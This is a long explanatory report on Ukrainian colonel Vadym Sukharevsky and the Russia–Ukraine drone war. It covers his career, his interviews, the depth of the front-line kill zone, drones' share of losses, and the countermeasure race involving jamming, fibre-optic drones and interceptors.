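# Vadym Sukharevsky on what the Russia–Ukraine drone war means for future warfare

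## Who Sukharevsky is and where he set out his views

Vadym Sukharevsky is a Ukrainian colonel who in June 2024 became the first commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, the branch of Ukraine's armed forces responsible for air, sea and ground drones. It was the first such branch in any country. In the two years after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, small, cheap drones had gone from a useful extra to an essential weapon for both armies. Sukharevsky ran the branch for about a year. During that year and the months before it, when he was preparing to set up the branch, he gave a series of interviews about how drones had changed the fighting. He also warned that NATO armies were unready for this change and predicted that unmanned systems would fight every later war.

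### Career

Sukharevsky was an infantry commander before he worked with drones. In April 2014, as a senior lieutenant of airborne troops, he fired on Russian-led fighters near the eastern city of Sloviansk although his men had orders not to shoot. *Першим прийняв бій з Росією* (2024, updated December 2026), a biography by the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал, describes him as officially the first Ukrainian soldier to open fire on the enemy in the Donbas.

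He had no drone that spring. In Ukrinform's *All future wars will be unmanned wars* (2024), he recalls telling his subordinates that they could hit a great deal if they had one. He began using drones later, as a battalion commander; from 2016 he led a marine battalion near Mariupol. He said that every mission then had a drone overhead and that his men corrected the fall of every munition from the air. In 2017 his marines and a volunteer unit began dropping grenades from drones onto enemy positions. He joked at the time that this was a weapon of terrorism, not of victory.

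By 2022 he commanded the 59th Motorised Infantry Brigade, which used up 50 to 60 drones on an average day of fighting. He also sent a ground robot loaded with explosives against the Russians that year, and told Kabachynskyi in *A Conversation with Ukraine's Deputy Commander-in-Chief* that he did so "with great success".

On 6 February 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree ordering the creation of a separate drone branch. Days later he made Sukharevsky a deputy to the new commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, responsible for unmanned systems, as Meduza's *Zelensky names new deputies to freshly appointed AFU Commander-in-Chief Oleksandr Syrskyi* (2024) reported. On 10 June, the defence minister appointed Sukharevsky to command the new branch.

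Zelensky replaced him in that post on 3 June 2025 with Robert Brovdi, known as "Magyar". Ukrainian Military Pages' *President Removes Sukharevskyi from Position as Commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025) quotes Zelensky's reason as "a greater focus on combat matters". Brovdi had traded grain before the invasion. He built his drone unit from a company in 2022 to a brigade by 2024, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Zelenskyy appoints new commanders of Air Assault Forces and Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025). Sukharevsky became deputy commander of Operational Command East, one of the army's regional commands, with orders to modernise it.

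Zelensky's explanation for the change may be incomplete. The Kyiv Independent cited a report by the broadcaster Suspilne, whose anonymous military sources said relations between Sukharevsky and Syrskyi had been tense from the start. They said the president had bypassed Syrskyi in choosing Sukharevsky, and that Sukharevsky and Syrskyi avoided meeting in person. Nobody has confirmed this on the record.

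Syrskyi lost his own post in July 2026, when Zelensky gave way to the largest protests of the war and named Mykhailo Drapatyi commander-in-chief (Livingstone, *Who is Mykhailo Drapatyi?*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, after a report from Drapatyi, Zelensky approved Sukharevsky as commander of the marines. Syrskyi's departure may have cleared the way, but that is a guess. The appointment returns Sukharevsky to the troops with whom he first used drones. One of the three tasks Zelensky set him is to bring more technology into the force, according to РБК-Україна's *Вадима Сухаревського призначено командувачем морської піхоти ЗСУ* (2026).

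### What the new branch was for

Ukraine had many drone units before it had a drone branch. The Warsaw research institute OSW (2025) dates the first drone assault companies to the beginning of 2023 and counts more than 60 drone formations, from small subunits to regiments. Skill varied between units and did not spread from one to another. Sukharevsky told Kabachynskyi that everyone had seen the videos of small drones diving into tanks, but that they showed the expertise of particular people, and the front was 1,000 kilometres long. He wanted a command that would collect the best methods and spread them through the whole army.

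In August 2024, Sukharevsky gave Ukrinform a long and rather administrative list of his tasks, including doctrine, legal support, ammunition, field tests and dealings with manufacturers. Training was perhaps his first priority, because he believed that even a large number of drones would achieve little with poor pilots. Officer training was a particular gap, since the armed forces had never had an institution that taught officers to command drone units.

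The branch set up a training ground where units play out a battle from a command post. Air strikes, air reconnaissance and ground robots operate at once under heavy jamming. Meanwhile, the soldiers test different software and means of communication on a shared picture of the battlefield to find out which links fail before the enemy does.

By August 2024 Ukraine had authorised more than 170 different unmanned products for combat, and Sukharevsky worried that without guidance, manufacturers would perfect machines that troops at the front no longer wanted. The branch also had more than a dozen units in combat by then, and it planned long-range strikes on Russia and occupied territory.

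The branch never controlled all of Ukraine's drones. The navy, the air force and most ground brigades kept their own, so it was partly a fighting force and partly a school and laboratory for the others. Zelensky's June 2025 remark about combat suggests he wanted it to fight more. In February 2025, Ukraine had already grouped five of its most effective drone units, including Brovdi's, into an initiative called the Drone Line.

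Sukharevsky compared the founding of the branch to the creation of the first air forces, and to the arrival of warplanes and tanks early in the twentieth century. The comparison is partly promotion by the branch's own commander, but there is also an argument behind it. Citing a friend, he told Ukrinform that armies use what they have always had well but are conservative about anything new. A new weapon needs its own tactics and procedures, and people who have grown up with it. A separate branch provides a place to develop them, much as separate air forces did for aircraft, which were first used to support armies.

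The comparison has since gained some support. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) reported that by November 2026 Russia had its own Unmanned Systems Forces and was expanding their structure. Russia's imitation is decent evidence that Ukraine's organisation was worth having, but it doesn't settle whether historians will rank that organisation with the birth of air power.

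### The machines and the basic terms

The most common surveillance drones at the front are quadcopters, which are small, have four rotors and can hover and film. Many are commercial models such as the Mavic, and soldiers use them to find targets and correct artillery fire. Sukharevsky told Kabachynskyi that a brigade lost on average six Mavics by day and about as many by night. He told Ukrinform that more than a hundred brigades were fighting. At that rate, they would lose over a thousand Mavics a day in total.

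Fixed-wing reconnaissance drones fly like small aeroplanes and watch a wider area. Of these, Sukharevsky mentions the Russian Orlan most often. In the interview used for Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s FPV “air defenses” slash Russian drone reconnaissance capabilities* (2025), he recalled that in 2022 seven Orlans working with Russian artillery could stop Ukrainian movement for up to 11 hours.

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies using its onboard camera. It usually carries an explosive and destroys itself on the target, so units use many of them. Heavier bomber drones, such as the type nicknamed "Baba Yaga", drop their load and return to be reloaded. They also carry supplies. At Krynky, a Ukrainian bridgehead across the Dnipro river, drones sustained troops who were very hard to reach by other means. A mothership drone carries smaller drones. Sukharevsky's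 units had a model that carried two FPV drones up to 70 kilometres and then relayed their signals, according to Reuters' *NATO armies unprepared for drone wars, Ukraine commander warns* (2025).

Long-range attack drones fly hundreds of kilometres or more to strike refineries, airfields and cities. Ukraine makes its own, and Sukharevsky calls their missions "deep strikes". Russia's best-known type is the Shahed, an Iranian design that it launches in large numbers with cheaper decoys meant to use up the defenders' missiles.

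Interceptor drones, which are built or adapted to destroy other drones in the air, were still a fairly new idea when Sukharevsky spoke of them. Ukraine's defence minister announced that the country had brought down more than 33,000 Russian drones of various types with interceptor systems in March 2026, a monthly record (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The branch also works on the ground and at sea. Ground robots are unmanned vehicles that carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines or fight. In early 2025 Sukharevsky estimated that thousands were operating at the front. Ukraine, which has hardly any fleet, used naval drones, or unmanned boats, against Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Some carried air-defence weapons for use against helicopters.

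Most of these machines depend on radio. Electronic warfare means jamming or faking the signals that drones use for control, video and navigation. Two countermeasures come up repeatedly in the interviews. A fibre-optic drone receives its commands through a thin cable that it unspools in flight, so there is no radio link to jam. Automated targeting is software that steers a drone to a target that a human pilot has selected on the camera image, which helps when the link drops near the end of the flight. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so a hundred Shaheds launched on the same night are a swarm only if they coordinate.

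### The interviews and how to read them

Sukharevsky gave the earliest of the main interviews to Illia Kabachynskyi for United24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform. It is undated, but he was still deputy commander-in-chief and cited results for the first quarter of 2024, which suggests the interview took place that spring. He talked mostly about why the branch should exist. The longest text in English is his interview with Ukrinform, the state news agency, on 31 August 2024, which includes his prediction about future wars and the fullest list of the branch's tasks.

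Radio Liberty's Donbas.Realities project published the third interview, on deep strikes, lasers and the hunting of Russian reconnaissance drones, on 3 February 2025. Reuters interviewed him on 19 February and published the story on 5 March, leading with his warning to NATO. In the last interview, with RBC-Ukraine in April 2025, he described wars in which one swarm fights another while people watch and adjust. He also made shorter comments between these interviews, such as his statement in Interfax-Ukraine's *One hundred percent of drones, flying on Russian territory, of Ukrainian production* (2025) that every drone striking Russia is made in Ukraine.

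The known interviews end there, though later ones may exist, particularly in Ukrainian. Censor.NET's *Sukharevskyi appointed Deputy Commander of OC East* (2025) quotes his farewell statement from June 2025, but it concerns his team and the principles on which he founded the branch. His views on record so far therefore date from between spring 2024 and spring 2025, and the field changes considerably in a year.

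He was also a serving officer, speaking for his own branch during a war. Ukrinform ran its interview in a series called "Victory Commanders", and the questions are friendly. He withheld some information for good military reasons, including exact drone numbers and the countermeasures Ukraine had found against fibre-optic drones. Many of the figures are official Ukrainian ones that outsiders cannot easily check, and some came from other people. He credited Syrskyi, for example, with the figure for drones' share of destroyed targets.

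His admissions deserve more trust than his boasts because they reflected badly on his own branch. He told Ukrinform that Russia probably had more reconnaissance and FPV drones, and that too few people were volunteering for drone units. He conceded to Reuters that Ukraine could not fully supply its strike drones with munitions. In the Ukrinform interview, he called working with Ukrainian manufacturers a pleasure in one hundred per cent of cases, but a little later described drone operators going without sleep to re-solder cables and wire up poor-quality trigger devices of unknown make.

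English readers mostly get the Radio Liberty and RBC-Ukraine interviews through summaries, which get some details wrong. In February 2025 Sukharevsky said that, "summing up 2024", his units had carried out more than 220 deep-strike operations and launched more than 3,500 drones. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine launches 3,500 drones in deep strikes on Russia* (2025) included that quotation, but its opening sentence attributed the figures to the past six months. Euromaidan Press gave them for 2024 but credited them to Ukrainian forces in general rather than to his units. Two months later, dev.ua's *Commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces Sukharevskiy*, a summary of the RBC-Ukraine interview, said they covered the nine months since the branch began.

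The six-month and calendar-year versions are compatible because the branch existed only from June 2024. The nine-month version is less plausible, because it would mean that the deep strikes had almost stopped after the winter. Somebody probably reused an old total. There is a similar discrepancy in the count of destroyed air-defence systems. In the February interview, "more than 15" was the two-month total for a single regiment, Nemesis, but in the April summary it was the nine-month total for the entire branch.

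## The kill zone and drones' share of battlefield losses

Near the front line in Ukraine, drone crews on both sides watch the ground day and night and attack almost anything that moves. Soldiers call this strip of ground the kill zone. Sukharevsky seems not to have used the phrase. It does not appear in the English texts of his interviews, and searches in English and Ukrainian found no use of it by him elsewhere. But he described much of what produces the zone, including strike drones that reach far behind the line and robots that take over dangerous routes. The best-known figures for its depth come from other commanders.

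### How the zone works

The term "kill zone" comes from ambushes, and the US Army's manual on tactics defines it as the area where ambushing troops concentrate their fire. Shumlianskyi (2025), in *The Kill Zone of Modern Warfare*, describes the kill zone in Ukraine as an area of elevated risk where destruction is far from certain, since infantry can stay in it for months. He argues that it depends more on reconnaissance and coordination than on firepower. With enough shells and good intelligence, artillery could in theory do the work of strike drones.

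An attack usually begins with a surveillance drone. Crews try to keep one over each area constantly by sending up a replacement before the last one leaves. Gadzynska, Kelm and Kulchinskyi, in *20 kilometers of the gray zone. The front line has become blurred*, drew on interviews with ten Ukrainian soldiers and found that drones fly at heights from 100 metres to 5 kilometres. A sergeant quoted by Shumlianskyi estimated that the two armies together have around 50 drones in the air at any moment. When a crew sees movement, it passes the position to an FPV pilot, a bomber crew or a gun battery. FPV drones are cheap enough to use against a single soldier, and if one misses, the pilot can launch another.

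This is slower than it looks in the videos. Shumlianskyi says each pilot launches one drone every 10 to 15 minutes and hits 20 to 40% of the time, or roughly one or two hits an hour. Pilots in the same area often have to take turns because most FPV drones use analogue links and frequencies are limited. A few pilots therefore cannot stop a large group that attacks all at once. The kill zone needs many crews, and they have to see the attackers early.

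### What it does to armour, infantry and the wounded

Vehicles suffered first because they are large and easy to see. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025), Ukrainian drones had made large mechanised attacks ineffective by late 2024. Russian troops then tried motorcycles, golf carts and buggies, until better Ukrainian drones made even the motorcycles difficult to use.

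In July 2026, Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, whose 7th Airborne Assault Corps fights near Pokrovsk in the Donetsk region, said that as a result, an infantry fighting vehicle could no longer realistically bring 20 to 30 Russian soldiers close to his positions. The Russians now come on foot in twos and threes, using riverbeds, trees and bad weather. *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep*, the Euromaidan Press article that reported his remarks, also cites the outlet's earlier estimate that 60 to 70% of these infiltrators die before they reach Ukrainian lines.

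The defenders have spread out too. Gadzynska and colleagues describe burrows of two to four square metres that hold one to three people, far from the next position. A heavy machine gun is of little use there because firing it reveals the burrow. Reuters' *Inside Ukraine’s Kill Zone* found that infantrymen often act as lookouts who avoid fighting and call in drones to kill the enemy.

Reaching such a position is perhaps the hardest part of holding it. Soldiers ride part of the way in pickup trucks and walk the rest with 20 to 40 kilograms of equipment, in rain or fog or at dawn or dusk. Commanders would like to relieve them every few days, but a stay can last dozens of days. Large drones drop them food, water and ammunition in packages of 10 to 20 kilograms. On the road from Druzhkivka to Kostyantynivka, KVIA reported, troops move almost entirely on foot, past the burned-out vehicles of people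 who had tried to outrun the drones.

Wounded soldiers may be unable to walk or crawl out of the kill zone, and drone crews look for the vehicles and groups of stretcher-bearers that could evacuate them. In October 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Seven Days Inside the Killzone* described an underground infantry command post in Donetsk region. Soldiers carried in men with severe leg and foot injuries, and one wounded man who had lost contact with his unit made his own way back. At least one of the injuries came from a mine. To help units that cannot evacuate casualties quickly, the army has begun issuing portable kits that send heart readings and ultrasound images to hospital doctors.

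### Robots on the dangerous routes

Sukharevsky's answer to these dangers was to use robots in place of soldiers where possible. "If a robot can engage in combat or interact with mines, it should," he told Kabachynskyi in 2024. He estimated that thousands of ground robots were at the front by early 2025, and said that with them fewer soldiers had to enter dangerous areas to deliver supplies or fight. StratNews Global's *NATO Not Ready For Modern Drone Wars, Says Ukraine Commander*, a reprint of his Reuters interview, gives no other source for the estimate.

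The later evidence supports him, at least on supply. The Institute for the Study of War reported in November 2025 that robots handled nearly half of all logistics for some brigades near Pokrovsk. Indyukhova (2026), in *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'*, watched a unit in the Kharkiv region load several of these robots, which carry between 200 and 700 kilograms, at midnight. One, nicknamed "Dream", set off with its pilot 40 kilometres away and a reconnaissance drone overhead. It stopped halfway when a Russian drone appeared, and about an hour later it was attacked and its cargo burned. The commander said it was "just a machine" and expected mechanics to repair it. The other deliveries got through.

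However, these robots have reduced journeys on foot without ending them. Some soldiers interviewed by Gadzynska and colleagues saw robots as a last resort with many technical faults, although their experience dated from late 2024 and early 2025. Another reason for using robots is that Ukraine is short of soldiers, and *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front that machines increasingly hold as a result.

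### How deep the zone is

Sukharevsky told Radio Liberty in February 2025 that FPV drones were hitting targets up to 34 kilometres behind enemy lines, Euromaidan Press reported. He also said a "Baba Yaga" bomber had struck a Buk-M3, a valuable Russian air-defence missile system, 57 kilometres behind the line. These distances show how far individual strikes had reached, but they give little indication of the risk on an ordinary road that far from the front.

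In April 2025, a sergeant in the 24th Mechanised Brigade put the depth of the "grey zone" at 5 to 6 kilometres, and 7 in places (Hubina, 2025, *Grey zone at front significantly expands due to massive FPV drone use*). A year earlier it had been between 500 metres and 2 kilometres. Sukharevsky's longest FPV strikes thus reached about five times as deep as the strip the sergeant considered contested.

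The strip then grew quickly, although the published figures do not rise smoothly:

- In summer 2025, RBC-Ukraine reported a drone strike zone of up to 15 kilometres on each side of the line.
- On 14 October 2025, Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, said the kill zone extended up to 10 kilometres, as Kizilov (2025), in *Kill zone" on Ukrainian front line now 10 km wide*, reported.
- At the end of that month he said it had expanded to 20 kilometres, according to Vialko, in *Ukraine's frontline kill zone grows to 20 km*.
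- In May 2026, Brovdi, Sukharevsky's successor, estimated 25 kilometres or more on both sides, as Levytska, in *Kill zone on both sides of front line reaches 25 km*, reported.
- In July 2026, Lasiichuk gave 20 to 25 kilometres for the eastern front and expected 30 by the end of the year.

The zone is very unlikely to have doubled in the second half of October 2025. Syrskyi did not explain the jump, but he may have changed what he was measuring, since his second statement referred to the growing concentration of Russian strike drones. Brovdi's figure is the most useful because he defined it as the depth at which repeated movement becomes dangerous. He based it on data on regular flights and successful strikes, and excluded the maximum range of individual drones. A figure based on range alone would be far higher, because Ukrainian drones were by then patrolling roads up to 160 kilometres from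 the front line.

People also use the terms "kill zone" and "grey zone" differently. Gadzynska and colleagues reserve "kill zone" for the innermost strip, at most 10 kilometres wide, where the two sides' positions mix. They call the wider band of 20 to 30 kilometres the grey zone. An army spokesman in Ukrinform's *'Gray zone' on some parts of front* uses the two terms interchangeably for a zone of up to 10 kilometres.

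The depth of the strike zone also depends on where drones are launched. In *Occupiers are launching drones from Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad*, a spokesman for Lasiichuk's corps measures the Russian zone from the launch sites, which Russia has moved into the ruins of the two cities. A drone with a 30-kilometre range reaches 20 kilometres past the front line when launched from 10 kilometres behind it, and 28 kilometres past when launched from 2 kilometres behind. An army can therefore deepen the zone without new technology by capturing cover near the front.

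Outside observers agree that the kill zone has grown. In *The Kill Zone*, the analysts Lee and Putiata describe it expanding from a couple of kilometres to 15, 20 or more. Myre (2026), in *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*, puts it at 10 to 20 miles (about 16 to 32 kilometres) on both sides. The top of that range already matches Lasiichuk's forecast for December, but may not apply to his sector.

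### What "60% of targets" means

In February 2025, Sukharevsky told Reuters that "even the commander-in-chief" was saying drones destroyed more than 60% of targets. He was probably referring to a figure Syrskyi had published less than two weeks earlier. Balachuk (2025), in *Drones caused 66% of Russian equipment losses in January, Ukraine's commander-in-chief says*, quotes Syrskyi as attributing 66% of Russian equipment losses in January to strike drones, with FPV drones responsible for the largest part. If so, Sukharevsky's percentage was consistent with Syrskyi's, but "targets" is a broader category than equipment losses because it can include soldiers, dugouts and antennas.

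Later figures from officials are higher, but they measure different things. In January 2026, Zelensky said that drones destroyed more than 80% of enemy targets (President of Ukraine, 2026). Lasiichuk said that drones caused 70 to 80% of the damage on both sides in his sector and artillery under 30%, and that the ratio had reversed since 2022. Thomas (2026) reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that in September 2026 the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95%.

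These figures should not be read as a rise from 60 to 95%, because a strike is an attack and may achieve little. Shumlianskyi notes that a small FPV drone's warhead is so light that destroying one vehicle can take dozens of hits. Drones could therefore make nearly all the strikes and still cause a smaller share of the losses. It is also difficult to divide credit for a loss among the weapons involved. In a count of destroyed equipment, a tank stopped by a mine and then burned by an FPV drone may be credited entirely to the drone, while a surveillance drone may get no credit for finding a target that a shell destroys.

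In late October, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) reported the Defence Ministry's total, which averages a little over 30,000 a month. Lasiichuk estimated in July that Russian losses from all causes exceeded 30,000 a month. Either drones now cause almost all Russian casualties, leaving very few to artillery, mines, bombs and rifles, or, more likely, the two counts cover different kinds of wounds.

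Ukraine has better records than most armies have had. Zelensky said that drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025 and that the army recorded every strike. Units earn electronic points for confirmed hits, which they exchange for drones and other equipment. The recordings make it harder to invent hits, but the points give drone crews a reason to claim every hit they can, and artillery crews have no cameras on their shells to record theirs. Drones' share of losses may therefore look somewhat larger than it is. Even after a generous correction, drones would probably still be the main cause of Russian losses.

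Units outside the branch that Sukharevsky founded account for most of the targets destroyed by drones. According to Litnarovych in *Ukraine’s USF Say Areas 1,500–2,000 km Inside Russia*, Brovdi said in April 2026 that the Unmanned Systems Forces accounted for about a third of all targets destroyed, with about 2% of the armed forces' personnel. If drones account for 80% of all targets destroyed, other units' drones are responsible for more than half of that share.

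### How many drones this takes

Sukharevsky's figures allow a rough estimate of annual drone use, though he did not give one himself. If 100 of the brigades at the front each used 50 to 60 drones a day, as his own had, they would need between 1.8 and 2.2 million a year (50 or 60 × 100 × 365). Ukraine says it made 2.2 million FPV drones in 2024.

The close match is partly luck, because some brigades fight much harder than others and separate drone units also use large numbers of drones. His daily figure also dates from his time as a brigade commander, which ended in early 2024, and consumption had probably risen since. In August 2024 he told Ukrinform that a single pilot used FPV drones "by the dozens every day". A few such pilots would exceed his old brigade's total. He also told Reuters that one brigade could make 6,000 to 10,000 drone munitions a month, or about 200 to 330 a day. Some drones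 drop several munitions, but this still suggests a brigade that used more drones than his did.

At Shumlianskyi's hit rate of 20 to 40%, 1.8 to 2.2 million FPV drones would produce roughly 365,000 to 880,000 hits a year. Zelensky's figure of 820,000 for 2025 falls within that range, although it covers a later year and every type of drone. This rough estimate shows why Sukharevsky talked so much about manufacturers, since an army that fights this way uses up drones as it uses up shells.

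### Pokrovsk and the limits of drones

The kill zone restricts both armies, but Russia has also used it to take ground. Its advance into Pokrovsk in autumn 2025 followed months of drone attacks on Ukrainian supply lines. The Institute for the Study of War calls such attacks partial battlefield air interdiction, meaning air attacks just behind the front that soon affect the fighting.

From spring 2025, Russian crews hunted vehicles on the roads to the front, often with fibre-optic drones that jamming could not stop. By mid-July, Ukrainian officials had restricted civilian traffic on a highway that in places ran 40 to 50 kilometres from the fighting. Soldiers had to walk 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. When Ukrainian units turned to heavy drones and ground robots for supply, Rubikon, a Russian organisation of specialist drone units, attacked those too. It also targeted Ukrainian drone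 pilots.

The defenders scattered to survive, and small Russian groups slipped through the gaps. A Ukrainian officer said no more than 10 Russians could get into the city on a clear day, but 30 to 40 could in rain or fog, when Ukrainian drones flew less. At least 250 Russians were in the city by late October.

Drones were one of several reasons Russia reached Pokrovsk. Russia also committed at least 170,000 troops, and Ukraine was short of infantry to fill gaps and of artillery to use when the weather grounded its drones. Even so, the 39-kilometre advance from Avdiivka took 21 months, an average of about 60 metres a day. Russia took the ruins of Pokrovsk in early 2026, but the Institute for the Study of War later found that the city's fall had not opened the way to further manoeuvre. Ukraine had been killing Rubikon's pilots since at least August 2025, and by early 2026 the organisation was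 much less effective.

Some analysts therefore give drones only part of the credit when Ukraine's defence improves. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an analyst from the London defence institute acknowledges that Ukraine is using drones better but attributes "much more" of its recovery to combining them with infantry, artillery and other tools. Shumlianskyi sees the kill zone as a workaround for shortages of infantry, conventional firepower and officers, and warns that a position without soldiers will eventually fall however many drones fly overhead.

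Sukharevsky's summary to Reuters was fairly modest and easy to accept: "If it wasn't for drones, everything would be a lot worse." Drones have let a smaller army hold a very long front with few soldiers, but the shortage of soldiers still mattered at Pokrovsk.

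## The race of countermeasures with Russia

Sukharevsky compared the technological race at the front to the Cold War between NATO and the Soviet Union. "For every action, there was a counteraction," he told Kabachynskyi in spring 2024. By his account, Ukraine flew more drones, so Russia strengthened its electronic warfare. Ukraine improved its drones and its own jamming, and Russia sent out "turtles", vehicles under improvised armour. Ukraine then began steering some drones through a cable. The main difference from the Cold War is speed, since countermeasures in Ukraine often appear within months and both armies test them in combat straight away.

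### Jamming and the first answers to it

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone uses until the pilot loses the video feed or control. OSW's *Game of drones* reports that Russia deployed thousands of jammers along the front, and cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75% of both sides' drones in 2024. At that rate, a pilot has to launch four drones on average for one to get past the jammers, and that one may still miss.

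The easiest way to counter jamming is to change the drone's radio frequency. A jammer covers only certain bands, so a drone on another band gets through for a short time, until the enemy notices and jams that band too. Changing frequencies also leaves the army with many kinds of radio, some of which work in one sector and fail in the next. Jamming can also cut off the jamming side's own drones.

Armour helped against the drones that got through. Russian crews covered tanks with cages and metal sheets to keep explosions away from the hull, but these "turtle tanks" were heavier and hard to see out of. OSW estimates that 60 to 80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, largely because of armour and jamming. Even so, the added armour did not keep large mechanised attacks viable. Automated targeting is another way to counter jamming, as it guides the drone over the last few hundred metres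 of its flight.

Jamming remained useful in 2026. In LB.ua's *A 25-km exclusion zone on both sides*, Brovdi described Russian infantry attacking with ten portable jammers, "under a dome" that no standard drone could penetrate. In June, Российская газета's *Командир РФ Варяг рассказал о дронах ВСУ "Баба-яга" на оптоволокне* (2026) repeated a Russian war correspondent's account of new devices protecting an occupied highway, each covering about 20 square kilometres. Российская газета is a state newspaper, which makes it a weak source for how well the devices work.

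### Fibre-optic drones

The cable on a fibre-optic drone defeats jammers and carries a sharp picture with almost no delay. Hills do not block the signal, the drone can fly into a building, and the pilot can sit underground. But the drone costs more, needs a larger battery, carries less explosive and manoeuvres less well.

These drawbacks are easier to accept where jamming is heavy. Suppose, for illustration, that a radio drone costs $500 and a fibre-optic one $1,000. If jamming stops three out of four radio drones, it takes four of them, costing $2,000, to get one through. That is twice the price of the fibre-optic drone. Where there is little jamming, the radio drone is the better buy.

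In spring 2024 Sukharevsky said that Ukraine was already using fibre-optic drones and called them promising and cost-effective. By February 2025 he sounded more worried. In dev.ua's *We must use this technology to our advantage*, he said that Russia had started using them the previous summer and was expanding again, and that the electronic warfare systems in which Ukraine had invested "billions" were ineffective against them.

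Ukraine had tried the idea first. According to OSW, Ukrainian forces had early models in 2023 but dropped them in favour of AI guidance. Russia fielded large numbers from early 2025, and they helped it push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region.

Sukharevsky wanted Ukrainian diplomats to ask partner countries to limit Russia's supply of fibre. The idea was reasonable but unlikely to achieve much, because about 90% of the fibre on the market comes from China. Ukrainian manufacturers depend on the same supply.

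Russia did run short of fibre-optic drones for a time. In autumn 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) cited a Russian blogger's complaint that there were too few to hunt Ukraine's heavy bombers. Russian developers were by then fitting fibre-optic cable to the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, with claimed ranges of 20 to 40 kilometres. Any shortage had probably eased by 19 November 2026, when NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reported that Russia was using more of these Molniyas in several sectors.

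Ukraine has also expanded its use of fibre-optic drones. Sukharevsky said in February 2025 that the authorities had approved models from more than 14 manufacturers in recent weeks, most with a range of 10 to 15 kilometres. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic models now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A Russian air-defence officer told state media in June that Ukraine was also controlling heavy bomber drones by cable. He gave his side a 50% chance of jamming them, which is odd because they have no radio link, but he also mentioned using guns and FPV drones against them.

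The cable restricts a drone's movement, and Sukharevsky thought an effective defence could exploit this weakness. One attempt is Chaharnyk, a Ukrainian barrier designed to cut the fibre. Its developer says it is already in use on the battlefield, according to Radio Liberty's *"Умная колючая проволока"* (2026).

### Hunting reconnaissance drones

The second strand of the race is defence against drones, which at the front began with reconnaissance drones. Sukharevsky recalled that Russia could once fly up to 40 fixed-wing reconnaissance drones at a time over an area of 50 by 50 kilometres near Kherson. In 2022, seven Orlans had been enough to halt Ukrainian movement. Euromaidan Press reported him as saying that by February 2025, FPV drones used as interceptors had cut such flights by a factor of dozens.

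Reconnaissance drones are suitable targets for ramming by FPV drones because they fly slowly and stay in the air for a long time. An FPV drone also costs much less than the reconnaissance drone it rams, while an anti-aircraft missile may cost more than its target.

Sukharevsky's "dozens of times" is hard to accept for the whole front, though more believable for the worst sectors. Ukraine shot down 1,104 reconnaissance drones in October 2026, about 36 a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). Losses do not show how many were flying, and 36 a day along more than 1,000 kilometres of front could still mean far fewer drones overhead than Kherson once had. But Russia was clearly still sending many of them 20 months after he spoke.

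Russia also made its aircraft harder to intercept. ISW reported that by September 2025 most Supercam reconnaissance drones carried a receiver that detected an approaching interceptor's radio signal, turned the aircraft away and jammed the interceptor's video. A Russian company then announced a detector for another frequency, extending the competition over radio bands to equipment on the aircraft themselves. Russian units also flew more camera-equipped Gerberas, which cost less to replace than Orlans.

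### Interceptors against Shaheds

Sukharevsky described a similar exchange over Ukraine's cities. Ukraine met the first Shaheds with thousands of mobile fire groups, crews with machine guns on pickup trucks. Russia then changed its tactics and flight altitudes. In early 2025, he said Ukraine was "starting to shoot down" Shaheds with FPV drones. According to dev.ua, he expected a "constant technological pursuit" to follow.

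He was right on both counts. Euromaidan Press (2025) counted sixteen Ukrainian companies with interceptor drones that July, and the cheapest drone cost about $1,000. By early 2026 Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day, and in February interceptors accounted for 70% of the Shaheds shot down in the Kyiv region, according to Just Security. In March the American think tank FPRI (2026) said that fewer than 10% of Shaheds hit their targets. Drapatyi said on 6 December that Ukraine could stop 95 to 100% of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

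Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) in *A war of drones*. They blame Ukraine's military and political leaders for failing to see this coming. Ukraine's fastest interceptors typically reached 300 to 400 kilometres per hour, which was too slow. Mobile fire groups used to have about a minute to react but could now have as little as six seconds, Katola (2026) reported in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*. The commander of one such crew near Kyiv compared the work to "chasing a pig in the forest" in ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026).

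Ukraine's results have improved since:

- In September, it shot down about 55% of 2,730 jet-powered drones.
- In October, about a third still got through, according to Katola (2026), in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*.
- In one week of late November, it shot down 77%, as Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reported.
- On 6 December, Drapatyi gave a figure of at least 80%.

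However, Russia launched more of them, so the number getting through hardly fell. About 1,230 got through in September (45% of 2,730), and 255 did in the November week, a rate of nearly 1,100 a month.

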